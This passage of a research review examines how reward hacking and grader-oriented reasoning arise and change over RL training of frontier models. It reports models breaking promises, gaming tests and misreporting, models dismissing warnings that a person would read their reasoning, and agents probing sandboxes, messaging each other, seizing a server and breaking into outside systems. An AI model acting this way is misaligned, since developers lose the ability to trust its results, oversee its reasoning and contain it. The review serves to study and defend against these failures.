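where f is one option, such as double quotation marks, and R is the share of rollouts that use it. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Since a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, the main results use log odds, replacing each R with ln(R/(1 − R)).

One of the researchers' tests applies the measure to a choice that matters. To finish a coding task, the model needs a file-editing tool, but it can get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. In the documents for this test, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree about whether honesty or finishing the task matters more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the log-odds gap calculated from those rates.

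| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents, and those in which the grader rewards finishing the task barely changed how often it did so. Only the documents in which the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. The early checkpoint became more honest after either set, perhaps because both drew its attention to promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap between the two sets at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

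### How firmly the gap rose

For the coding habits, Højmark and colleagues used four evenly spaced checkpoints. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested all 144 copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap between the grader and each rival widened from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the gaps between rivals changed comparatively little.

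The researchers also calculated the probability that the late gap exceeded the early gap, given the rollouts they had sampled.

| Coding tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises done as an agent | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
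| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is weakest for the programming exercises, which most resemble a coding agent's ordinary work. In the other ten sets, the code is part of a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, and the probability exceeded 0.95 in 20 of 30 comparisons. The rise may therefore be stronger in situations that look like tests than in everyday programming.

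The figures of 1.000 also overstate the certainty, because they account for chance in sampling rollouts but not in training each copy. Højmark and colleagues trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller open model, the rates spanned 4 to 6 percentage points. The true variation is probably larger, because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning. On the ten added sets, about 11% of the longest fifth of reasoning samples did so at the late checkpoint, compared with 1% at the early one. The gap could have grown because the late checkpoint remembered the documents at the right moment. Højmark and colleagues recalculated the gap using only rollouts that recalled a preference correctly, and it still grew on average. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's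 rollouts on each of the ten sets, so the check is weak. Remembering may also be part of the tendency itself, because a model that thinks more about graders has more occasion to recall facts about them. Consistent with this, the model's reasoning almost never mentioned the preferences of users, leadership or EU law.

A simpler version of the measure, which stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, gave a different result. Both the early and late checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one leaned no further, and on many comparisons it leaned less. The researchers argue that a capable model recognises a stated conflict as a test and does what it thinks the tester wants. They also found that the late checkpoint generally followed prompt instructions less closely, which would reduce its measured lean towards the grader whatever its motives.

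These are plausible reasons to prefer the documents. However, Højmark and colleagues also fault the prompt version for not showing the rise they expected from continued RL, so the documents' agreement with that expectation isn't independent evidence of the rise.

Tests on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew give the measure better support. They trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and the measure mostly identified the right authority. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one coding habit, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of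 GPT-OSS 120B and 33 for the original, compared with 15 and 2 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that GPT-OSS adopted cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5 had.

### A hint against an instruction

The tests of metagaming are elaborate, and a model may misbehave in them for many reasons. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the situation to one choice. The prompt asks for one kind of number, but a field elsewhere in the prompt offers a reward for an odd number. The gaming rate is how often the model gives an odd number.

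The late checkpoint had a higher gaming rate than the early checkpoint or production o3 under every wording of the instructions, although the wording had a large effect on the rates. Over training, the model increasingly followed hints in fields named "reward", "score" or "grade", but it did not follow hints in fields named "cost" or "loss". This makes it less likely that the model was just reacting to a conspicuous detail in the prompt. By the end of this stretch of training, it would even decode a hint written in an intentionally unreadable programming language and act on it.

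Explicit warnings reduced gaming but did not end it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt described this as misaligned and unwanted, or when the prompt made a check on its answer almost certain. When told that a person would read its reasoning, the model sometimes concluded that this was a bluff.

The environment's designers caution that such results are hard to interpret. The results show which reading of an ambiguous prompt a checkpoint favours, and the field had no connection to any real reward. Production o3's lower rate also has more than one possible explanation, because o3 may have recognised the set-up as a trap. Whether safety training removes the tendency or hides it is a separate question.

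### More thought about reward, but not more cheating

A growing tendency to think about reward is different from a growing hack rate. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the rate of successful reward hacking observed across all of o3's training environments remained "very low" throughout the stretch. They give no figure, and the rate includes only successful hacks that someone detected, so failed attempts could have become more common without affecting it. Companies' accounts of exploits in their own runs provide separate evidence on this point.

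A model can learn a narrow exploit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about its reward. Conversely, a model that strongly pursues reward will work honestly wherever honest work earns the most. In the survey test, reasoning about oversight and reward increased over training, but the rate at which the model falsified its answers fluctuated and ended close to where it began.

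The Redwood models show that training a model to cheat raises its grader gap, but not that a larger gap predicts more cheating later. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could give early warning of reward hacking during a run, but acknowledge that nobody has validated this.

There is still reason to expect a connection with late exploits, because a model that habitually reasons about what the grader will accept should try exploits more often. That would raise the base rates of many exploits at once, so they would appear earlier. The habit could also carry over to new environments, where a trick learned for one checker would fail. Neither study tested these possibilities.

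In the o3 results, too, reward-seeking was already present at the early checkpoint. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring it out, both the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, and their final actions targeted it in 39–42%. Anyone who ran those tests on the early checkpoint would have found the tendency, but would have seen much less sign of how strongly the model's honesty would come to depend on the grader.

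It is unknown how short such a run would have been, because neither study gives the number of steps or the amount of compute between the checkpoints, and "early" does not mean the start of RL. The results therefore can't be compared with a 200-step pilot or used to estimate how quickly the gap grows. OpenAI also decided which stretch of training the researchers could study, and its staff co-wrote both papers. Outsiders can't repeat the tests without the checkpoints.

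Højmark and colleagues point out that their evidence for a rise comes from one run of one model family. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that metagaming also increased during more recent runs, but they don't identify those models or give rates. A single run can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of the particular tasks and graders o3 trained on. A change in the mix of environments during this part of training could have produced the same rise.

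## What AI companies have disclosed about their own training runs

OpenAI let outside researchers compare checkpoints of o3, but outsiders know only what the developer chooses to disclose about most large runs. For example, OpenAI has said that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, but the published measurements of how this changes during training come from o3.

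Companies have described exploits that nobody planted, in real training runs far larger than the published experiments. They rarely give a step count, and they have seldom trained a second model without the flaw for comparison. An exploit that a company noticed late in a run may also have started earlier.

### Late detection in Claude Sonnet 3.7

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it "did not detect until late in training" Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack. The remark does not identify the exploits, the training step or how staff found them.

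The cheating may have begun late, or it may have begun early and gone unnoticed. Suppose the odds of an exploit appearing in a rollout grow by 1% per training step. A team that occasionally reads a hundred rollouts will probably notice the exploit once it appears in about 1% of rollouts. A team that scans every rollout automatically could notice it at one in 10,000, about 460 steps earlier. Anthropic says it has been building tools to monitor such behaviour since Sonnet 3.7, which suggests that it had few of them while training that model. Late detection is therefore at least as good an explanation as late onset. The tendency remained in the released model, which took shortcuts in some of Thaman's standard tasks.

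*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025 by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, reports anecdotally that agents discovered more complex and harder-to-detect exploits as the company scaled up RL. Scaling up can mean more steps, bigger batches or a stronger starting model, so this observation doesn't show that longer runs were the cause.

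### Four months to trace a verbal habit

No one noticed that OpenAI's models were overusing the word "goblin" until the models were already on sale. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Both had become more common, but not yet common enough to seem alarming.

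OpenAI looked again after GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and found that the words were concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality. It then had Codex, its coding agent, compare RL training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The comparison led OpenAI to the reward that favoured the words, about four months after the first check.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to that model's prompt in Codex. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training examples also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unusually often, much as Prime Intellect's bonus words had made other words more common.

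A longer pilot would not necessarily have exposed the model's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI notes that the habit did not show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric, so someone had to think of counting the mentions.

### Three days of training undone

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun to write these notes even when the prompt did not. It also kept adding disclaimers and caveats to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, changed the environments to stop the model learning it again, and resumed training.

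If the run had stopped three days earlier, it would have looked clean, at least by the standard Anthropic used to pick the checkpoint. But we can't tell from the three-day figure how many training steps those days contained, or whether they came near the start or the end of the run.

The model may also have been writing notes to the reviewer at the earlier checkpoint, too rarely for anyone to notice. If so, going back to that checkpoint would only delay the exploit unless the environments also changed. But repairing the environments without going back would have left the habit in the weights. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a model that had stopped cheating after such a repair quickly relearned the exploit once the faulty tests returned.

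Fixing one exploit can lead to another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a February report from the team behind the Qwen models. When the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-hosting site, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. An exploit that appears late in a run may therefore be the model's response to a fix rather than a result of longer training.

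### The freeze of April 2026

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training runs, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged, and staff could not keep up with the faults. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real thinking, which would make later cheating harder to spot.

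In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review before entering another run. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the share a model could exploit was smaller.

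How quickly a developer adds environments complicates any claim about when exploits appear. If a faulty environment enters the mix at step 3,000, its exploit can't appear before then, and a pilot on the earlier mix would miss it even if the pilot ran just as long. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

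### Eight weeks before anyone noticed

At a security conference in August 2026, OpenAI researchers described what their models had done during training that spring and summer. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* gives the dates. On 8 May, a model could not finish a spreadsheet task because its sandbox, the sealed environment it worked in, blocked files that the task linked to. The model began probing the sandbox's limits and found a way to leave messages that other models could read. One of the models reached the internet on 26 May. On 26 June, a model took full control of the server that was supposed to contain them.

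About a week later, in early July, the extra load crashed the server, and OpenAI's staff noticed. The problem had begun eight weeks before the crash. Staff wiped the server, fixed the weaknesses and resumed training, unaware that the models had been exchanging messages. The models broke in again within days.

The models were getting around an obstacle, which may not be the same as fooling a verifier. Rogero argues that OpenAI reinforced this behaviour by continuing to train. Training would have reinforced it only if the rollouts that used the server scored higher than the others in their groups.

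Anthropic took longer to discover an incident, although it occurred in testing rather than training. In August 2026 the company learned that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a security test in January. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set containing the incident. After that summer's incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch attempts to probe or escape them.

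### Rates measured through five Claude runs

Anthropic's assessment of those incidents, published in September 2026, reports how often a behaviour close to reward hacking occurred early, midway and late in RL for five models. Anthropic calls the behaviour biased reasoning. It used a language model to flag training episodes (rollouts) in which Claude recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. In Mythos 5's training, the model decided that the tests would not check something in 42.1% of the flagged episodes, guessed what was in the answer key in 15.5%, and found a loophole in the rules in 12.7%, so most of the flagged episodes resemble reward hacking.

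| Model | Early in RL | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

None of the five runs shows the rate rising with training, and in two it fell. This is evidence against a general increase in cheating over long runs, and it comes from frontier models.

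The overall rate is weaker evidence about particular exploits. If one kind of environment supplied 1% of the episodes and the model went from never cheating there to cheating half the time, the overall rate would rise by half a percentage point, about the size of the ordinary variation in the table. Anthropic also repaired environments and changed the mix, so a falling rate could reflect better environments. The classifier counts only cases in which the model wrote out its excuse, and Beigi and colleagues found that written reasoning can leave such things out.

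Anthropic separately examined a group of tasks in Mythos 5's training that asked the model to use a simulated website or application. In some of them, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The model tried workarounds, such as inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other accounts, and justified them on the grounds that nothing was real. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of the run. In the affected kinds of task, their rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training.

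Theory predicts that an exploit will become more common on impossible tasks if it earns reward. The decline suggests that these actions mostly earned no reward, or that Anthropic had fixed or removed many of the tasks by then. The company says its regular monitoring led to most of the fixes, but it doesn't say when during the run it made them.

### Models that Anthropic trained to cheat

Anthropic has also run two experiments on environments it knew to be flawed. The earlier one, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), used coding environments from the company's own training. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce it in open models. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to cheat in these environments deceived people, interfered with monitoring and sabotaged safety research far more often. Further training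 on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. If a model began to cheat late in RL and then had this further training, a developer who checked it only in conversation could miss the misbehaviour.

The team had more success with inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that if it cheats, it is at least following instructions. Rogero notes that later work found gaps in this method too.

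In 2026 Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, on 80 environments from its real training runs. In each environment, either monitoring had caught a model cheating during at least one run or reviewers had found that a model could cheat. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

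Anthropic later put Hacker-Opus in a simplified replica of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. Hacker-Opus carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error bar about 26% to 52%), while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. In tests with no obvious grader and no way to score well by misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned, so it could have passed an ordinary checkpoint audit.

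Chance can't explain a contrast that large, but the extra RL might explain part of it. In its August account, Anthropic compares the trained model with the same model before this training and with the company's public models. A copy trained for just as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would show how much of the change came from the loopholes. Anthropic takes the result as a sign that its work on environments prevented worse incidents, and it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

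The experiment also provides little evidence about timing, because Anthropic already knew of a weakness in every environment. In this respect, Hacker-Opus resembles the small models trained on planted loopholes. The experiment gives a reason to care whether a real run develops widespread cheating, but no estimate of how often or how late that happens.

### Screening before a run and repairs during it

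Technical reports from late 2026 describe in more detail how models search for exploits. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reports that its MiMo models tended to cheat in early experiments. One model, asked to fix a bug in an old copy of pytest, a tool for running software tests, installed a newer release and read the fix there. Others downloaded the corrected file or looked up the discussion where programmers had agreed on a fix.

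Xiaomi turned some of these cases into training examples in which the model notices the error and corrects itself. It also removed leftover files that could reveal solutions and cut off network access. It then used a dedicated "hack agent" to search the cleaned environments for ways to cheat. The agent found many exploits that the models had never used in training, and Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and searching until the agent found no more.

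In the final run, a grader model compared the rollouts on most coding tasks and set the reward to zero wherever it could confirm that a solution depended on a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout, where 2% would be about 500 of the roughly 25,000 rollouts in each step. This figure excludes any cheating the grader could not confirm.

Xiaomi's run had many rollouts but perhaps few updates, since its record of interruptions covers 30 steps. If the run was about that long, it contained roughly 750,000 rollouts, and an exploit with a base rate of one in 100,000 would have appeared seven or eight times even without reinforcement. At the growth rate in Prime Intellect's experiment, the exploit would have reached only about 1% of rollouts by step 30. A low hack rate in such a run is reassuring about exploits that were common at the start, but much less so about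 rare ones.

Xiaomi also trained a smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, with and without the grader, a rare controlled comparison from a developer. Without the grader, the model increasingly hid errors, loosened validation and changed settings to suit the tests. Most of these workarounds fall short of outright cheating, and a detector for leaked answers would not count them. The grader also rewarded better-written solutions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of penalizing cheating from the effect of rewarding quality.

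Early experiments exposed similar leaks elsewhere. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved fixes from a project's version history or copied finished code from a build folder. The developers deleted the leaked material and restored the protected test files, so that changes to the tests could not affect the score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring each submission in a separate environment. A judge model then inspected the submissions that passed, and any it classed as cheating received zero reward. Other judges examined tasks that no rollout had solved, to determine whether they were hard or broken. Looking up an old version of a file takes little skill, which may be why short experiments were enough to reveal these exploits.

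*Avalon-M1* (2026) also describes an audit of its environments before launch, but says the real test came during training, when increasingly capable models were trying to maximise the reward. Over the run, the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some fixes closed leaks. One environment, for example, had returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Others repaired broken tasks, such as those with empty descriptions. The total therefore overstates the number of exploits, and it doesn't separate faults that a more thorough audit could have found before training from any that only a more capable model could use.

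One of the leaks was in MiMo, a coding environment with reference solutions on a branch of its version history. If this is a public version of the environments Xiaomi screened, either Xiaomi released it before the clean-up or its hack agent missed the leak.

Outsiders can test the finished models. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested models in 25 scenarios and found cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic have been unusually open about cheating in their training runs, yet their models cheated least in these tests, so the number of incidents a company discloses is a poor guide to how much its models cheat.

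## Whether longer training reduces exploitation

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models with a lot of RL, yet those models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. One possible explanation is that cheating disappears in a long enough run. As a model trains, it learns to do more tasks properly, and it gains little by cheating on tasks it can do.

### Why honest work might win in the end

Honest attempts may eventually earn more reward than an exploit, because few checkers accept an exploit every time. The exploit may crash the program, a monitor may catch it, or the developer may add a stricter test partway through the run. A correct solution passes in all these cases. An exploit also works only on tasks whose checkers have the matching fault, so a model that uses it everywhere loses reward on the other tasks, where a correct solution would still pass.

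The growth formula shows how an exploit could spread and then decline. Let a be the share of exploit attempts that the verifier accepts, and q the share of honest attempts. The log odds of the exploit change by η(a − q) per step, where η is the learning rate. The exploit spreads while q is below a and declines once q exceeds a.

Suppose the exploit has a base rate of one in 10,000, the verifier accepts it 90% of the time, and η is 0.02. The success rate of honest attempts rises steadily from 30% to 99% over the first 1,000 steps and stays there. The exploit rate peaks at about 1.8% near step 870 and returns to one in 10,000 around step 3,800. A developer who stopped at step 1,000 would therefore find more exploitation than one who stopped at step 4,000. The exploit rate falls more slowly than it rises because the exploit's success rate starts 60 percentage points above that of honest attempts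 and ends only 9 points below it.

This argument assumes that the model can learn to solve its tasks, since an exploit always earns more than honest work on an impossible task. It also assumes that the exploit earns less reward than honest success. A test function that the model has replaced may accept everything, in which case honest work can at best earn the same reward as the exploit. A bonus like Prime Intellect's "silver" adds to the reward for honest work, so the exploit remains worthwhile even when the model can solve the task. A model that can recognise faulty checkers can use the exploit only on those tasks and lose no reward elsewhere.

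For longer training to reduce exploitation, the model must also have an incentive to abandon an exploit that already scores well. It has no such incentive on a task where every rollout cheats successfully.

### Cheating that fell and came back

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Rui Wu and Ruixiang Tang found that cheating attempts fell without any intervention. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Both models date from before developers routinely used RLVR, so earlier RL was unlikely to have shaped how they cheated. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. As in the experiment by Wong and colleagues, the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step.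 Both models went through the same three phases with all five random seeds.

| Steps (approximate) | What the models did | What happened to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Often rewrote the tests, using checks that their own solutions failed | Stayed low |
| 10–25 | Mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems | Stayed low, because the problems were hard |
| 25 onwards | Replaced the tests with a line that printed a success message | Rose as successful cheating took over |

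In one early rollout, Phi wrote a function to check whether two strings are one edit apart, then wrote its own tests, one of which the function failed. The rollout scored 0.5, the same as an honest solution that compiled but failed. Training could therefore discourage Phi from writing its own tests only when another attempt at the same problem succeeded.

The decline in the second phase is therefore weak evidence that models cheat less as they get better at solving tasks legitimately. The models stopped using an exploit that seldom worked, and later found one that always worked and earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution.

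Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in between taught the models what a passing answer looks like, which helped them cheat better. Another possibility is that the models occasionally wrote the print-only version from the start, and it took about 25 steps to spread. Counting print-only rewrites in the first ten steps would help distinguish these explanations.

By the end of training, Phi cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without access to the test function, Phi solved only 1.2% of the problems honestly and Llama 1.9%. Copies trained without that access solved 15.2% and 6.8%, and cheated on only 2.5% and 1.9% when later given access. Both groups trained for 200 steps, so the difference came from the flaw in the environment.

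More training would have been unlikely to stop Phi from cheating. If Phi still tried to solve the problem honestly in one rollout in 1,000 and succeeded in 15% of those attempts, then at 256 rollouts per step, a correct honest solution would appear about once every 26 steps and earn no more reward than the cheating rollouts.

### Scarce honest reward

On easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer, did return. To separate the effect of reward from other differences between the problem sets, Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, trying limits of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of 256. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and led successful cheating to take over sooner.

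This is good evidence that being able to earn reward honestly delays cheating. Whether it prevents cheating is less clear, because Phi's honest run lasted only 200 steps. In the longer runs by Wong and colleagues, easier problems delayed cheating but did not reliably prevent it.

In Li and colleagues' toy multiplication model, wrong answers that worked on only one problem lost ground to the method that worked on all of them. This supports another part of the argument, but the model could not produce new tricks.

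Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. Biased reasoning fell in two Claude runs, but Anthropic also repaired environments. In the UK AI Security Institute's runs, cheating returned after collapses in reward, and Beigi and colleagues reduced cheating only by training on the true reward. None of these cases shows a language model abandoning an exploit that still earned reward under an unchanged verifier, then going thousands of steps without using it.

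### What low rates in released models can tell us

Gray Swan's tracker found cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest.

If long RL were enough to suppress cheating, the companies that used the most RL should have the lowest cheating rates. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to check this for current models, but the little we know suggests otherwise. xAI was apparently already spending heavily on RL by Grok 4, yet Grok 4.7 cheated about half the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also one of Google's smaller, faster models, so any difference between its cheating rate and that of OpenAI's flagship could come from size as well as training.

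The tracker's figures cover only 25 scenarios, so a rate near 4%, like those of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, could mean occasional cheating in many scenarios or constant cheating in one. The average doesn't show which, but constant cheating in one scenario would suggest a specific weakness that developers had missed.

Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among its customers and says co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Google and xAI did badly despite being customers, so a general bias towards clients doesn't explain the ranking. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

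Repairs and penalties during training are a simpler explanation for low exploitation rates than longer training. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers describe efforts to prevent reward hacking during training and to reduce it in released models. Wu and Tang measured the effect of penalties in a run of fixed length. When a judge model penalised rollouts that seemed to game the evaluator, Phi's final hack rate was 31.6% instead of 99.9%. When they reduced the advantage of rollouts whose internal activations resembled shortcut-taking, the rate was 24.9%.

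A dispute about OpenAI's models raises the same question. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol and probably had similar training. A large improvement in alignment would therefore have required OpenAI to correct serious reward hacking quickly, using new techniques. The post presents this as a reason to doubt the improvement. If the improvement is real, the same reasoning suggests that it came from new techniques rather than longer training.

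A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2026 OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take the card's findings on evaluation awareness into account. Rogero concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which would make their cheating harder to catch with a fixed set of scenarios.

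Results from different benchmarks can't establish whether longer training reduces exploitation. *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding benchmark, found explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the same companies later led Gray Swan's ranking. That could reflect a real improvement, but the tasks and models changed, and the companies had another year to fix their environments.

### Alignment training at a fixed length

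An OpenAI experiment shows that a small change in what a model trains on can reduce cheating without extra training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model with the same amount of compute. One copy trained on the company's standard mix of RL tasks, and for the other they replaced 5% of that mix with invented conversations that rewarded beneficial traits, such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The conversations covered 15 traits and 12 subject areas, including health, law and education.

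The copy with the new conversations scored better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all tests. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used data from real users, so the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller than the overall average.

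The most relevant result comes from a third copy, whose 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 and the standard copy scored 0.136. Health conversations can't have taught it to avoid particular coding tricks, so they seem to have strengthened a more general tendency towards honesty, although 0.400 still leaves plenty of room for cheating.

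Jagadeesh and colleagues then found that the choice of reward mattered more than the subject of the conversations. They trained a copy of the model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven.

More frequent refusals explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. The model with the full set of traits refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard copy. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the model with the full set of traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Refusing may also be the right response to an impossible coding task.

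The experiment doesn't show what happens over a long run. The researchers' health comparisons come from step 200, and they don't report how the model scored on the impossible coding tasks before RL. So we can't tell whether standard RL made the model cheat more and the new conversations prevented that increase, or whether the conversations made it cheat less than it did before RL.

Another of their results hints at an effect of training length. When they later trained models to give bad medical advice, the score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.36 for a model that had not yet had RL, but by only 0.08 for the model with beneficial-trait RL. The researchers acknowledge that large amounts of RL might make existing behaviour harder to change, whatever the training rewarded. If so, a long run could preserve cheating as well as honest behaviour.

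In Anthropic's work on inoculation prompting, strict warnings against reward hacking led to far more deception and sabotage in models that learned to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

### When extra steps help, do nothing or harm

The simple growth model can show how the effect of training length depends on the tasks and the verifier. The table keeps the earlier assumptions, with a base rate of one in 10,000 and an honest success rate that starts at 30% and levels off at step 1,000.

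| Final honest success | Share of exploits accepted | Hack rate at step 1,000 | At step 4,000 | At step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 1.6% | 0.007% | Almost 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 100% | 11% | 18% | 42% |
| 60% | 90% | 45% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Longer training reduces exploitation when the model can master the tasks and the verifier catches some of the cheating. Rejecting one exploit in ten is enough, although the reduction takes thousands of steps to appear. If the verifier rejects no exploits, exploitation stops growing once honest attempts always succeed, but it does not fall. Longer training also has no effect, at least within the lengths tested, on models that never start cheating, such as six of the eight models trained with RL alone in Countdown-Code.

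In the third row, honest work fails only once in a hundred attempts, but that is enough to keep the exploit growing. In the last row, the model never solves the tasks reliably, and cheating takes over even though the verifier rejects some of it. The real outcome could be worse than the table shows, because the calculation assumes that honest skill keeps improving while cheating spreads. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the models largely stopped solving problems honestly once cheating took over.

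A real run mixes these cases. Suppose 90% of tasks follow the first row and 10% follow the last, and the exploit doesn't spread between them. The overall hack rate would rise from about 6% at step 1,000 to 10% at step 4,000, even though cheating would almost disappear from the 90%. Longer training would not fix the other 10%, but repairing or removing those tasks would.

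## Forecasting from short runs when an exploit will take over

A developer who can't find and repair every faulty task may still want to know how long a run can continue before an exploit takes over. Extending the hack rate from a pilot run in a straight line can greatly overestimate this time. Suppose an exploit has a base rate of one in 10,000 and its odds grow by 1% per step. Its rate rises from 0.01% to 0.07% over a 200-step pilot. A straight line through those two points would not reach one half for more than 150,000 steps, but the actual rate reaches one half around step 920.

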